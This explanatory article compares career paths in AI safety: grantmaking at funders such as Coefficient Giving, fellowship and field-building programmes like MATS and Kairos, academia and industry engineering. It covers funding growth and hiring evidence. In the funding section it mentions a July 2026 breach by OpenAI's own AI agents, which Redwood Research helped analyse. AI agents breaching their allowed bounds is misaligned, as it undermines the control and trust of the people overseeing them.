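# Career paths in AI safety: grantmaking and programme roles compared with academic research and industry engineering

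## The jobs being compared and the money behind them

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and organisation-building aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Some people in the field think that harm could include human extinction. Most of the jobs are with philanthropic funders, non-profits that train new researchers, universities, and companies that build AI. Many people could work for more than one of these kinds of employer, and people already in the field give conflicting advice about which job does most to reduce the risk.

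### Five jobs

A grantmaker works for a funder, finding and investigating projects that might deserve money and recommending which to fund. Job titles include programme associate and programme officer. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on choosing jobs for their social impact, describes the work in detail. Some projects come in through a request for proposals, a public call describing work the funder wants to pay for, and a single call can bring in 500 proposals. The grantmaker looks for others at conferences or by asking people with interesting ideas what they would do with a million dollars.

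The grantmaker then investigates whether the project would matter if it went well and whether the applicants can run it. Applicants have reason to flatter their own record, so the grantmaker also talks to former colleagues and neutral experts. Rough calculations help with some questions, such as how many people are likely to attend a conference, but most AI safety grants depend on judgement. The grantmaker may fund only part of a plan, or promise more money at a milestone, and usually has to persuade a senior colleague or the donor to approve the grant. Senior colleagues and donors are also the main judges of a grantmaker's work, since much of the reasoning behind a grant stays private.

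Grantmakers call their work passive when they judge proposals that arrive, and active when they design a project and then find people to run it. *Project Tailwind*, a September 2026 call for founders of ambitious new initiatives, is an example of active grantmaking by Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder.

Open Philanthropy's November 2025 advert, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, covered three grades. The lowest had starting pay of roughly $126,000 to $171,000 and suited people with six months to two years of relevant experience, which could include a research master's degree or a mentorship programme. Starting pay in the highest grade went up to about $287,000. Published safety research helped a candidate but was not required.

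People in programme roles run the fellowships, courses, events or research management that help others enter AI safety or work in it. This is field-building, which means adding people, organisations and coordination to a field rather than doing its research. A programme manager at MATS, a selective fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, might recruit the mentors, sift applications, arrange office space and computing, and notice when a fellow's project has stalled. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) covers such programmes that take applicants from outside the usual hiring channels and pay them, cover their costs or charge nothing. Most require neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning. The employers are mostly non-profits funded by grants, so the funders who decide on renewals are important judges of the work. Much of their evidence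 is where past participants now work.

A PhD student spends several years at a university learning to do research by doing it under a supervisor. Anonymous reviewers judge the student's papers, and a committee judges the thesis. A professor chooses a research group's questions, raises its money, supervises its students and teaches. This makes a professor one kind of research lead, meaning a researcher who sets a team's questions and supervises others. AI companies and non-profits also employ research leads. Where universities grant tenure, colleagues and outside experts decide after some years whether a professor's post becomes permanent.

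A machine-learning engineer at a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind) builds and runs the software that trains, tests and monitors those models. Some engineers work in safety teams, while others make the models more capable, and people disagree about whether the second kind of job reduces risk at all. Managers and fellow engineers judge the work, and much of it never leaves the company.

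The funding for these jobs overlaps. Open Philanthropy's technical safety team gave general support to research non-profits such as FAR.AI and Redwood Research, and also paid for projects by academics. According to 80,000 Hours, most organisations on its job board are funded largely by grants, as is 80,000 Hours itself. Of the five jobs, only the company engineer's is funded mainly by investors and customers.

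### Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, was previously called GiveWell Labs and then Open Philanthropy. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, traces it back to the GiveWell Labs project in 2011. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It began funding AI safety in 2015 and, according to GiveWell (2017), became an independent organisation under the name Open Philanthropy in June 2017.

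Open Philanthropy announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It also turned its programme areas into funds that any donor giving at scale could join. Good Ventures had by then given over $4 billion with the organisation's help. Other donors had supplied over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. Most of this outside money went to global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Major-Gift Fundraising*, so the AI safety work still depended heavily on the couple behind Good Ventures. Donors of that size can change their minds, as Good Ventures did before the renaming when it stopped funding some of the smaller causes it had supported.

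Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson said the couple moved that stake into an undisclosed non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

### How fast the money has grown

The published totals count different things, and a reader who runs them together will get the growth wrong.

| Period | Amount | What it counts | Source |
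|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about $9 million | AI safety giving by all donors | 80,000 Hours |
| 2024 | $40 million | grants by Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety team | Open Philanthropy |
| 2025 | over $130 million, expected | grants by the same team | Open Philanthropy |
| 2025 | over $400 million | all AI safety giving by Coefficient | 80,000 Hours |
| 2026 | over $1 billion, planned | all AI safety giving by Coefficient | 80,000 Hours |
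| All years to mid-2026 | under $5 billion | AI safety giving by all donors, a best guess | 80,000 Hours |

Even so, one funder in 2025 gave more than forty times what the whole field had received eight years earlier. The weakness of the $400 million figure is that Coefficient gave it privately to the writer of the 80,000 Hours profile and had not published it by August 2026. The 2026 figure is a plan, and it does not quite fit with other reported figures. Smith reported in September that Coefficient was on track to give $2 billion in the year across all causes. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, puts the 2026 commitment to GiveWell's global health recommendations at $1 billion. That commitment and the 2026 plan would together use up the $2 billion, yet Coefficient also funds work on farm animals, biosecurity and many other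 causes. One of the numbers is probably imprecise or includes commitments paid out over more than a year.

Forecasts for the next few years are far larger. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the holders spend a tenth of that each year, they would give $37 billion annually. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that this would equal four or five Gates Foundations, though less than a tenth of all American giving. 80,000 Hours reports her estimate as a range of $37 billion to $100 billion a year. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* accepts the 10% rate as reasonable but warns that the whole forecast depends on the valuations of two volatile companies. All these sums cover every charitable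 cause, and nobody knows what fraction would go to AI safety.

Half of the condition has now come true. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026 and began trading the next day. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, separates the expected giving into three channels:

- The company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November. It has announced no timetable for paying anything out.
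- About half the staff take part in a donation scheme in which Anthropic matches their pledged shares, three for one for longer-serving employees and one for one for newer ones. TechCrunch estimated the pledges at $23 billion and the matches at $53 billion.
- The seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their own equity, or $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic's securities filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

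Excluding the founders, the total came to about $144 billion on 23 November, and each $1 change in the share price changes it by roughly $1.6 billion. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November of that year for most of theirs. Staff can also put shares in donor-advised funds, which are accounts for charitable giving with no annual payout requirement. 80,000 Hours estimates that hundreds of people at Anthropic and OpenAI worry about AI risk, which is a reason to expect some of the money to go to AI safety. But the first payments from a separate $50 million pledge by Anthropic went to a food bank, a winter shelter and similar causes in the San Francisco area.

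The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, held assets valued at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, though comparing the two figures is a little unfair because OpenAI completed the restructuring behind those holdings only in October. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that the foundation then approved $1 billion of commitments in eight months of 2026 and paid out several hundred million. That is still under 1% of its assets, far below Ransohoff's 10%. Only one of the foundation's three initial programmes, "AI Resilience", covers technical work on AI's risks.

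This funding could also shrink. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, writes that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Redwood Research, which helped OpenAI analyse a breach by its own AI agents in July 2026, had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading companies were to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One commenter thought the probability was higher than 10%. Chen suspects that older donors such as Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI, in which case a crash would reduce the money available from both older and newer donors.

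### How many people give it away

Julian Hazell, who had recently left Coefficient for a smaller funder, the Astralis Foundation, estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants. He spent twenty minutes on this estimate and called it low-confidence. His estimate rose to between 70 and 90 when he included programme leaders, advisers and people in related roles.

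Dividing Coefficient's planned $1 billion by 30 to 60 people gives $17 million to $33 million each. Including other funders' money would raise that average, and using the wider headcount would lower it to between $11 million and $14 million. Open Philanthropy's advert suggests a higher average on at least one team, where three technical grantmakers expected to give over $130 million in 2025. The headcount estimate rests on twenty minutes' work, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the true headcount would have to be several times larger before the average fell below a few million dollars. The average measures how much money each person handles. How much would go unspent if a job were left unfilled is harder to establish, and the advocates disagree about it.

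### What the advocates measure

Part of the disagreement between the paths comes from people valuing different things. Five of them recur:

- Influence, or how far a person changes what the field or the companies do. The hard part is counterfactual impact: the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the person not taken the job.
- Public credibility, or whether journalists, legislators and scientists outside the field give weight to the person's word.
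- Visible output, such as papers or software that strangers can inspect and credit to a name.
- Career development, which includes learning and also career capital: the skills, contacts, reputation and savings that open later jobs.
- The cost of making one's own path, in time, money and uncertainty, where no institution lays out the next step.

### Who is giving the advice

Most of the evidence is testimony. 80,000 Hours based its profile on interviews and case histories, and cites no study that follows comparable people into different jobs. This matters because the people on each path differ before they start. If former grantmakers know many people in the field, they may have met them through the job or known them before they were hired.

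Much of the praise for grantmaking also comes from people who were hiring. A 2023 question-and-answer session comparing the job with other paths was part of *New roles on my team*, a recruitment post for Open Philanthropy's technical safety programme. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, was recruiting when he wrote that a new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Hazell was between jobs at two funders when he made his count, and he used it to argue that more people should apply.

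80,000 Hours has the most direct conflict of interest. Its profile says grantmaking may be a well-suited reader's best route to social impact, but Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' primary funder and used to employ the profile's author, as the profile discloses at the start. AI companies and universities also recruit, and an engineer who praises work at Anthropic may own a lot of its stock. These interests don't make the claims false, but they do make concessions more credible than praise. 80,000 Hours makes several, including that a grantmaker's career capital may not transfer to jobs outside AI safety.

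## The case for grantmaking at a large funder

In October 2023, Max Nadeau asked a question in Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), a public "ask me anything" session held while the organisation was filling more than 20 jobs. Nadeau had joined its technical AI safety team as a programme associate two weeks earlier, and wanted to know how the job compared with technical research. Nadeau noted that researchers develop in a fairly clear way, through papers, degrees and prestigious job titles that bring public credibility, and asked what a programme associate gets instead. Ajeya Cotra, who led the team and had recently recruited Nadeau, answered the same day.

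### Cotra's answer

Cotra wrote that "research and then grantmaking" at Open Philanthropy had been excellent for her career. She thought it "pretty implausible" that graduate school, an engineering job at an AI company or any other path she could easily think of would have been comparably useful. If she had gone into academia and succeeded, she would by then have been a first- or second-year assistant professor, or just starting to apply for such posts.

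Instead she had written reports on less established subjects in a less academic style, given talks, and spoken to podcasters and journalists. She had also come to know many people in industry, universities and government through her funding and advising. She believed this had probably made her better known to AI companies, policymakers and even academic researchers than a PhD and a faculty post would have. She could also direct funding, which she could not easily have done as a new professor.

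Cotra also valued the skills that grantmaking teaches. A grantmaker learns to handle delicate differences in power, turn people down, give harsh feedback and make uncertain decisions whose results show fairly soon. She thought the job had made her more socially mature and practically effective than a research job would have, and that these skills would transfer to other work. She also said it left more room than a university or an AI company for questions that cross several fields and belong to no academic discipline, such as when very powerful AI might arrive. An independent researcher could have similar freedom, but not the money to fund large projects.

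She admitted one drawback, that at Open Philanthropy you have to "roll your own" career. Graduate students write papers and are judged on them, but Open Philanthropy required nothing comparable of its staff, or at least nothing that outsiders could see.

Cotra's comparison assumes she would have got a faculty post, which favours academia. But the timing favours grantmaking, because a first-year professor has barely begun to build a research group. A comparison ten years later might come out differently. Cotra was also the only judge of how well known she was, and she ran a programme at the field's largest funder, which most programme associates will never do.

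The phrase "research and then grantmaking" matters more than either of these points. Open Philanthropy hired Cotra as a research analyst in July 2016. She told 80,000 Hours in an interview published in February 2026 that she worked there for more than six years before making her first grant. In those years she published long reports on the online forum LessWrong, including work on when AI might become capable of transforming the world. She had been making grants for only about a year when she answered Nadeau, so much of her reputation must have come from her published research. A person hired to make grants would have less time for such research.

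Cotra's answer is better evidence for taking a research job inside a funder than for grantmaking, and such research jobs depend heavily on who is in charge. She said in the interview that Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the AI work, had wanted deep research done in-house. She thought that under different leaders Open Philanthropy would probably have paid an outside institute to do it. The 2023 hiring round did include research posts on her team, separate from the grantmaking ones.

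By 2026 she was also less enthusiastic about grantmaking as a job for someone like her. She described her urge to keep digging until she reaches an answer as "an uneasy fit" with it. She said that if she were starting again, she would probably try to join an AI safety research group instead of applying to Open Philanthropy. She now works on risk assessment at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Her later remarks don't contradict what she said about career development in 2023, because a job can help someone's career without suiting them. Her move to METR even supports part of what she said then, since her years at the funder evidently did not shut her out of research.

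### One grant from start to finish

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* sets out five stages, though the details vary between teams. Suppose a researcher wants to leave a university to start a small American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. A grantmaker meets the researcher at a conference and arranges a first conversation. If the idea seems promising, the grantmaker writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague, and they agree on which questions need answers. Coefficient does this early so that applicants do not spend time on detailed plans that are unlikely to be funded. Grantmakers often skip this step for people who applied through an open call and for renewals of about the same size. Some senior staff also have a small pool of money from which they can recommend grants without the standard approval process.

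Investigating a grant usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Complicated or multi-year grants take four to six months. The grantmaker asks what the researcher would do, why it would matter, what could go wrong, and how the plan would change with more or less money. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that he looks for the fact that would lead him to reject a proposal fastest, which leaves more time for strong proposals and keeps weaker applicants from waiting.

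References from former colleagues can raise questions that technical knowledge can't settle. 80,000 Hours gives an example blended from several real cases. An applicant's last project collapsed because they screamed at subordinates, but they have since had anger-management training and seem to get on with their current team. The grantmaker has to decide whether to count the episode against the proposal and, if the grant goes ahead, how to monitor the situation. For policy work, grantmakers also ask whether politicians would take the applicant seriously.

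The grantmaker next decides what conditions to set. They might fund the researcher's team for a different project, shorten the grant, move money between parts of the budget, or suggest hiring someone the applicant had not considered.

The grantmaker then expands the early note into a full case for the grant and sends it to a manager and senior leaders, who usually decide within one or two weeks. Occasionally their discussion leads to substantial changes, such as narrowing the proposal or adding money for another employee, and the grantmaker goes back to the applicant before resubmitting it.

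Once its leaders approve a grant, Coefficient generally recommends it to a partner such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which carries out legal checks, makes the formal decision and pays the money. More than 99.5% of the grants approved by Coefficient's leaders have been paid, so their approval almost always settles whether a grant is funded. In 2024 the median wait for payment after approval was 22 days for American non-profits, 50 for American universities and 76 for universities abroad. In total, the researcher in this example would wait roughly two to four months from the start of the investigation, or about a month longer if the money went through an American university.

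Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker on the AI governance team, wrote in *A personal take on why (and why not) to work on AI* (2025) that Open Philanthropy was fast for a large foundation but slow compared with start-ups and most other AI safety groups. Brewer attributed the slowness to senior staff being short of time. Junior grantmakers responded by spending longer on each case so that approvers would not need to ask follow-up questions. In May 2026 Brewer added that this description was out of date.

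After making a grant, the grantmaker typically checks on progress about every six months, by phone or with a form. Coefficient does not ask for formal written reports by default. If the non-profit wants more money when the grant runs out, the grantmaker investigates again and can now examine its record under that grant. Several grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they had tried to warn struggling grantees, who were then shocked when their grants were not renewed.

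A grantmaker can carry out all of these steps without a worked-out view of how the research would prevent a disaster. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that between 2015 and 2022 most of Open Philanthropy's technical grants were based on rules of thumb, such as whether an applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. She wanted a fuller argument for each line of research: which problem it addressed, why it might succeed and what success would change. She also gave the case against this approach, which is that building such arguments takes a lot of work and the funder gives out less money in the meantime. Even then, she said, experts still disagree and a sensible funder still funds a range of research.

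### Looking for projects that do not exist yet

Some grants fund a researcher who already has a plan. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's AI governance grantmaking, distinguishes these from two other kinds in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). Renewals mainly aim to expand the grantees that have done best. To create a new grantee, grantmakers identify something the field lacks, search for a founder and help the founder set up quickly. His examples of what was missing included a credible scorecard for AI companies, more outside auditors, and technology for checking that parties to an AI agreement are keeping to it.

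Muehlhauser wrote that his teams had moved towards creating grantees because they were not receiving good applications to fill many important gaps. Creating grantees takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications or renewing grants. To free up that time, the teams closed one of their standing calls for proposals, although he would have preferred enough staff to do both.

A narrow request for proposals is a less drastic form of active grantmaking. In late 2023 Cotra issued one for benchmarks, which are standard tests, of how well AI agents carry out tasks. She specified the properties a good benchmark should have, gave examples of good and bad ones, and used the application form to push people towards harder and more realistic tasks. The request led to $25 million of grants, and a broader companion call on AI's effects in the world added $2 million to $3 million. Cotra was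 fairly happy with the result, but conceded to 80,000 Hours that a sceptic could argue she might have put much less effort into each grant and funded twice as much across ten areas.

Sometimes an existing grantee starts the new project. While at Coefficient, Julian Hazell noticed that fellowships had a good record in AI safety and thought that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, could run one on practical policy skills. According to 80,000 Hours, the institute had already considered a fellowship, and Hazell's advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead. Credit in cases like this is hard to divide, since the institute also had the idea and did the work.

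One commenter under Muehlhauser's post, who had done some work at an incubator for new organisations, doubted that creating grantees is the best use of a capable person. In the commenter's experience, founding one organisation yourself usually does more good than getting other people to found a couple. The commenter's reasons were that a vision is hard to pass on and that anyone talented enough to carry it out is probably already doing something as good. The post contains a partial answer. Muehlhauser says that much of the success so far came from founders outside his staff's immediate networks, who went on to build large organisations. He does not name them, so readers cannot check how those organisations have done. The objection is also weaker for people who are good at spotting founders but would be poor founders themselves.

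Grantmakers spend much of their week on work that doesn't produce grants. Hazell guesses that such work took about a third of his time at Coefficient, but warns that colleagues may have had very different experiences. He advised grantees on strategy, wrote memos on what to fund, trained other grantmakers, and introduced people who might work together. Another Coefficient grantmaker, Alex Lawsen, told 80,000 Hours that he had done a "decent amount of targeted headhunting", especially for seats on grantees' boards. Other grantmakers have found a performance coach for a first-time chief executive and arranged media training for a researcher whose work was attracting journalists.

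### Influence over a field, control over the details

Brewer compares grantmaking with direct work (research, operations or anything else done first-hand) using a frame from a colleague, Jake Mendel. AI safety has limited money and talent, spread across many problems. A grantmaker can shift those resources across the whole field by funding neglected areas, advising important people and coordinating separate projects, but other people carry out the work and the grantmaker controls few of the details. A direct worker can control the details closely but adds only one person's effort to one part of the field.

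Brewer thinks a person should probably choose direct work when three things are true:

- The person is extremely confident that one particular problem matters most.
- The details matter so much that doing the work personally is much better than finding someone else to do it.
- The person has good reason to expect to be extremely good at it.

Brewer thinks anyone else should at least consider grantmaking, including people who could find others to do the work "within an order of magnitude or two" as well as they could themselves. That standard is very loose. If the people a grantmaker funds are a tenth as good, the grantmaker has to fund more than ten who would not otherwise have done the work to achieve more than they would by doing it themselves. If they are a hundredth as good, the number is more than a hundred. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient to fund dozens or hundreds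 of people in the first year, which makes ten look achievable, though some of those people would have found money elsewhere. The calculation also assumes that research contributions can be added together. Ten mediocre teams may never find what one excellent researcher would have found, and Brewer's second condition covers that case.

The frame fits senior people better than junior ones. Brewer acknowledges that a junior researcher may have little say over what to work on. A junior grantmaker also has limits, because senior staff approve the grants and donors can refuse to fund whole areas. Still, Brewer designed and wrote a request for proposals on AI evaluations within a year of joining, and colleagues at a similar level had each handled several complicated grants of more than $10 million. In the 2023 session, another recent recruit to Open Philanthropy said the hardest part of starting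 was how much responsibility the job demanded. Brewer and the recruit both worked for the organisation while it was hiring, and Brewer admits to bias in the post.

Brewer is more cautious than Cotra about the freedom to think, and warns that grantmaking will be a bad fit for someone who wants to spend nearly all their time on research questions. Grantmakers form their views mostly by talking and arguing with experts, then spend much more of their time acting on those views. Their knowledge can also become outdated because they have less time than researchers to follow new work. Cotra praised the room for unusual questions after a career spent mostly in research, whereas Brewer was describing what the job is like for someone hired to make grants.

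### From theoretical research to grantmaking

Jake Mendel made the switch that Brewer's frame is meant to help people consider. He describes it in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025), which he wrote after a year in the job, when his team was hiring. Before taking the job, he spent most of his time on what he calls "wacky theory math ideas". He worked mostly on whatever interested him, at odd hours and in odd places.

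Now he has a manager, a team and a list of things that need doing. He does not expect to have his name on any papers in the foreseeable future. He still talks to leading researchers, reads academic papers and argues about AI safety at conferences, but he rarely gets into the low-level technical detail. He says that thinking about which lines of research are promising satisfies much of the same interest.

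He spends most of his time trying to attract better proposals. He writes calls that describe the research Coefficient wants, pitches research ideas to promising people, and steers applicants towards more ambitious plans, one of which became the software-verification company Theorem. On large grants he often works with a generalist, who checks things like whether the organisation has a healthy board while he judges the science. They split the work this way because Coefficient has many generalists and few technical specialists, so a former researcher there can spend more time on technical questions than he expected.

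Mendel's background affects which grants the team makes. A fellow grantmaker who commented on the post knew less than Mendel about theory and about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The colleague thought the team would have made fewer and worse grants in both areas without him. Mendel could write a better call for proposals, judge applications faster and defend unusual grants to senior staff.

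Another commenter, who had criticised Coefficient and then held three calls with its staff, thought that most of its grantmakers still lacked a good technical understanding of the hardest parts of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The critic credited Mendel with a fair amount of this understanding. The critic thought the gap was partly because most people who talk to grantmakers want money for something specific, so grantmakers seldom hear a disinterested account of the science. This is a drawback for someone who leaves research, where colleagues have less reason to be agreeable.

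Mendel says he enjoys the job more than he expected. He sees people giving talks at conferences who would not be there without his grants, and his manager keeps pushing him to take on bigger projects. Cotra, who shared his taste for theory, found running the programme less satisfying. She told 80,000 Hours that she wanted to be able to answer strong critics from every side before she was comfortable with a decision, which the pace of grantmaking seldom allows.

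Few technical people have made Mendel's choice. Muehlhauser said in the 2023 Open Philanthropy session that two earlier technical grantmakers, Daniel Dewey and Catherine Olsson, had left for more direct work, and that it had been hard to find technical people who wanted to focus on grants. An advocate could take this as a sign that the job is undervalued, but it may equally mean that people who are good at research usually prefer to keep doing it.

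## The case for programme and field-building roles

Grantmakers can only fund projects that somebody is able to run. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run programmes for people entering AI safety, think the field is short of such people. In *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026), they wrote that the scarcest people are generalists, by which they mean programme managers, field-builders, operations staff, founders, and chiefs of staff, who take on some of a leader's work.

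Proponents of programme and field-building roles argue that AI safety now has more good technical and policy ideas than people to carry them out. They think each extra researcher therefore adds less than before, especially one outside the top tenth. More money would make the problem worse, because donations sit unspent when nobody can start or manage the organisations they are meant for.

Field-builders also argue that recruiting others can multiply a person's impact. *Concrete generalist projects in AI safety and how to do them*, a guide by staff and residents of a training programme for generalists, tells students that persuading one equally talented person to join the field can double their impact. This holds only if the recruit would not have joined anyway and the student does not give up equally useful work, such as their own research, to recruit them.

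### The numbers behind the claim

Kairos and Constellation count about 20 research fellowships, which they expect to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. About seven programmes for other kinds of work will train around 300, including journalists, policy staff and company founders. Kairos and Constellation estimate that the few places meant for field-builders lead to only five or ten hires a year.

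These totals exaggerate the imbalance. The research figure includes SPAR, a part-time mentoring programme run by Kairos, which expected to take well over 500 people in a single round. A person who does SPAR and then MATS in the same year would count twice. Training is also about as lopsided as employment. By the same authors' estimate, a few hundred people do non-research work and a few thousand do research.

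Their hiring evidence matters more. They say adverts for research roles attract dozens of qualified applicants, while adverts for non-research roles often draw hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people who meet the core requirements of commitment to the mission, good knowledge of AI safety and general competence. They base this on their own hiring, two years of running programmes, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders over six months. They had not asked the organisations for permission to name them, and they do not say how many hiring rounds the figures cover.

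They also had an interest in making this case, since the same post invited applications to their new programme for generalists. Kairos (2026) later announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving to cover two years, and thanked the funder for "substantially shaping" its new strategy. But Kairos was also hiring generalists, and the salaries it offered suggest that it believed it needed them. It had ten roles open, with base salaries of $105,000 to $145,000 for generalists and up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area.

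### Hundreds of applicants for jobs that stay empty

An employer can receive hundreds of applications and still find nobody suitable. Kairos and Constellation explain this by dividing operations work into two kinds. "Hard ops" covers finance, law and human resources, where an experienced professional can usually do the job without knowing much about AI safety. "Soft ops" covers jobs such as managing a programme or finding and placing people, where the two organisations think knowledge of the field matters more than professional expertise. A programme manager who does not understand the field may miss a good opportunity or spend months on a bad one.

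Open Philanthropy, which funds much of this work, has asked for similar knowledge. In *Program Associate/Senior Program Associate, Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 advert for staff to make field-building grants, it sought people who could debate AI safety proposals convincingly and explain why experts disagree, but did not require them to be able to replicate a technical paper.

People disagree about how long this takes to learn. A commenter who does soft operations work at a think tank argued that a really good manager can learn enough about any new field in two or three weeks, and that management skills are much harder to teach. One of the post's co-authors replied that programme managers in small organisations make strategic decisions almost every week. In their experience, newcomers can take months to learn enough to make these decisions well, and often never do. They accepted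 that larger organisations, where jobs are more specialised, can hire more widely.

Experience with hiring outsiders is mixed. One commenter who runs educational programmes had struggled with outside hires, and found many of the best staff by watching which volunteers got things done. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, hired its people and operations manager, Joping Chai, from outside the field. Chai had previously worked in consulting, e-commerce and Singapore's civil service, according to *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, the notice for a careers panel. But that job is partly human resources, where both sides agree outsiders can do well.

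The figure of zero to five cannot settle the argument, because it does not separate competence from knowledge of the field. If most of the rejected applicants were able people who knew little about AI safety, a few months' training or a less strict filter could ease the shortage, but if they were poor managers, it would take much longer to fix.

Some people with useful skills cannot find paid work in AI safety. *Experience of a generalist transitioning into AI safety* (2026) is a freelance web designer's account of spending six months redesigning websites for two AI safety organisations as a volunteer. Career advisers said the field needed such skills, but by June the designer had promising leads and no paid contract. The designer worried that people who care about the cause, and must work for nothing to get noticed, are easy to exploit. The case shows that "generalist" is too broad a label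 to guide a career decision. Web design is a specialist trade, so the designer's difficulty is not evidence that programme managers are plentiful.

Researchers may also still have more impact than generalists. Kairos and Constellation say only that generalists are harder to find, and deliberately avoid making a strong claim about which group has more impact. A job that is hard to fill offers more counterfactual impact to someone who could do it well, because the employer has no close second choice. But that impact also depends on how much the job achieves, so a very good researcher could reasonably ignore the shortage.

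### Running a fellowship cohort

MATS takes about 300 fellows a year and splits the work of running the programme between several staff. MATS's *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* describes one role, which involves finding promising mentors, gathering opinions of them and running the decision on which to accept. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. The acceptance rate for fellows fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025.

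Another manager runs the applications. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) describes how this worked for the summer 2026 cohort, when about 2,200 people applied:

1. Applicants described their background, chose broad subject areas and took a screening test graded by a language model.
2. A language model scored the remaining applications for research skill, technical ability and soft skills, and about 600 people went through.
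3. Those people applied to particular mentors' groups, which reviewed and ranked them. About 120 received offers, or roughly one in 18 of the original applicants.

The manager also has to find out whether the process picks the right people. Over three cohorts, scores on a commercial coding test predicted fairly well who got in, but had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. The analysis recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight. But mentors only rate people who were admitted, and if the test had already removed the weak programmers, it would look less useful among those who remained.

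Better selection may not improve a cohort much. Information from the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, even though MATS changed its process. According to the analysis, the pool of applicants limits quality more than the scoring does, which suggests a programme manager may do more good by attracting better applicants than by refining the rubric. Mentors' expectations might have risen with each cohort, though, in which case the flat average hides some improvement.

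Turning people down is a large part of the job. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, compared rejection letters from more than 20 organisations and found that some sent only a few generic sentences. ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, had seven versions of its letter. It encouraged overqualified applicants to apply as teachers and directed people who had chosen the wrong subject to a better one. The writer, who had received several rejections, warned that bad ones can drive capable people out of the field.

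Once the fellows arrive, staff arrange offices, computing, talks and deadlines. Later, they help the fellows find jobs and record where each one goes. Kairos used an AI agent to search for its past participants, checked the results by hand, and identified about 80 people in full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations. It attributes a large fraction of these outcomes mainly to its programmes, partly because many of the people had not dealt with any other AI safety programme. Neither this evidence nor its surveys of participants can show what similar people did after being turned away. Applicants who narrowly missed a place would make a useful comparison.

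### What a research manager does

A fellow at MATS has a mentor, who supervises the research, and a research manager, who helps with everything else. According to *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months*, written by a research manager, the fellow and mentor normally meet for 30 minutes a week to discuss what the fellow has done and what to try next. The research manager prepares the fellow to use that meeting well. They can also hold the fellow to a deadline or help them sort out a conflict with a collaborator, plan a career or fix bad sleep.

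Cameron Holmes, who managed research at MATS in London in 2025, describes the work in *About my Job*. Each fellow got a weekly meeting of about half an hour and roughly another hour of follow-up, though the load was uneven. Holmes read drafts, talked through planned experiments, helped with job applications and handled problems with computing and expenses. A manager might also condense meeting notes into a progress report for mentors, leaving out anything sensitive.

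Holmes found it hard to criticise plans, but made an effort to push back because being too supportive early on can let a fellow spend weeks on experiments that teach them nothing useful. This often did not require deep technical knowledge, since questions about priorities and uncertainties help even when the manager does not follow every detail, but a broad understanding of the research field was important. Holmes had studied aerospace engineering and spent ten years managing technical products in finance before joining MATS.

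The line between the two roles varies by organisation. Some research managers at MATS review code or comment on research direction, and Holmes's next employer, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses the same title for a significantly different job. Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's *Research Manager, AI Safety* says applicants will be helping fellows carry out their own projects, "not shaping their research strategy," which is an important limit for anyone who wants to be a research lead.

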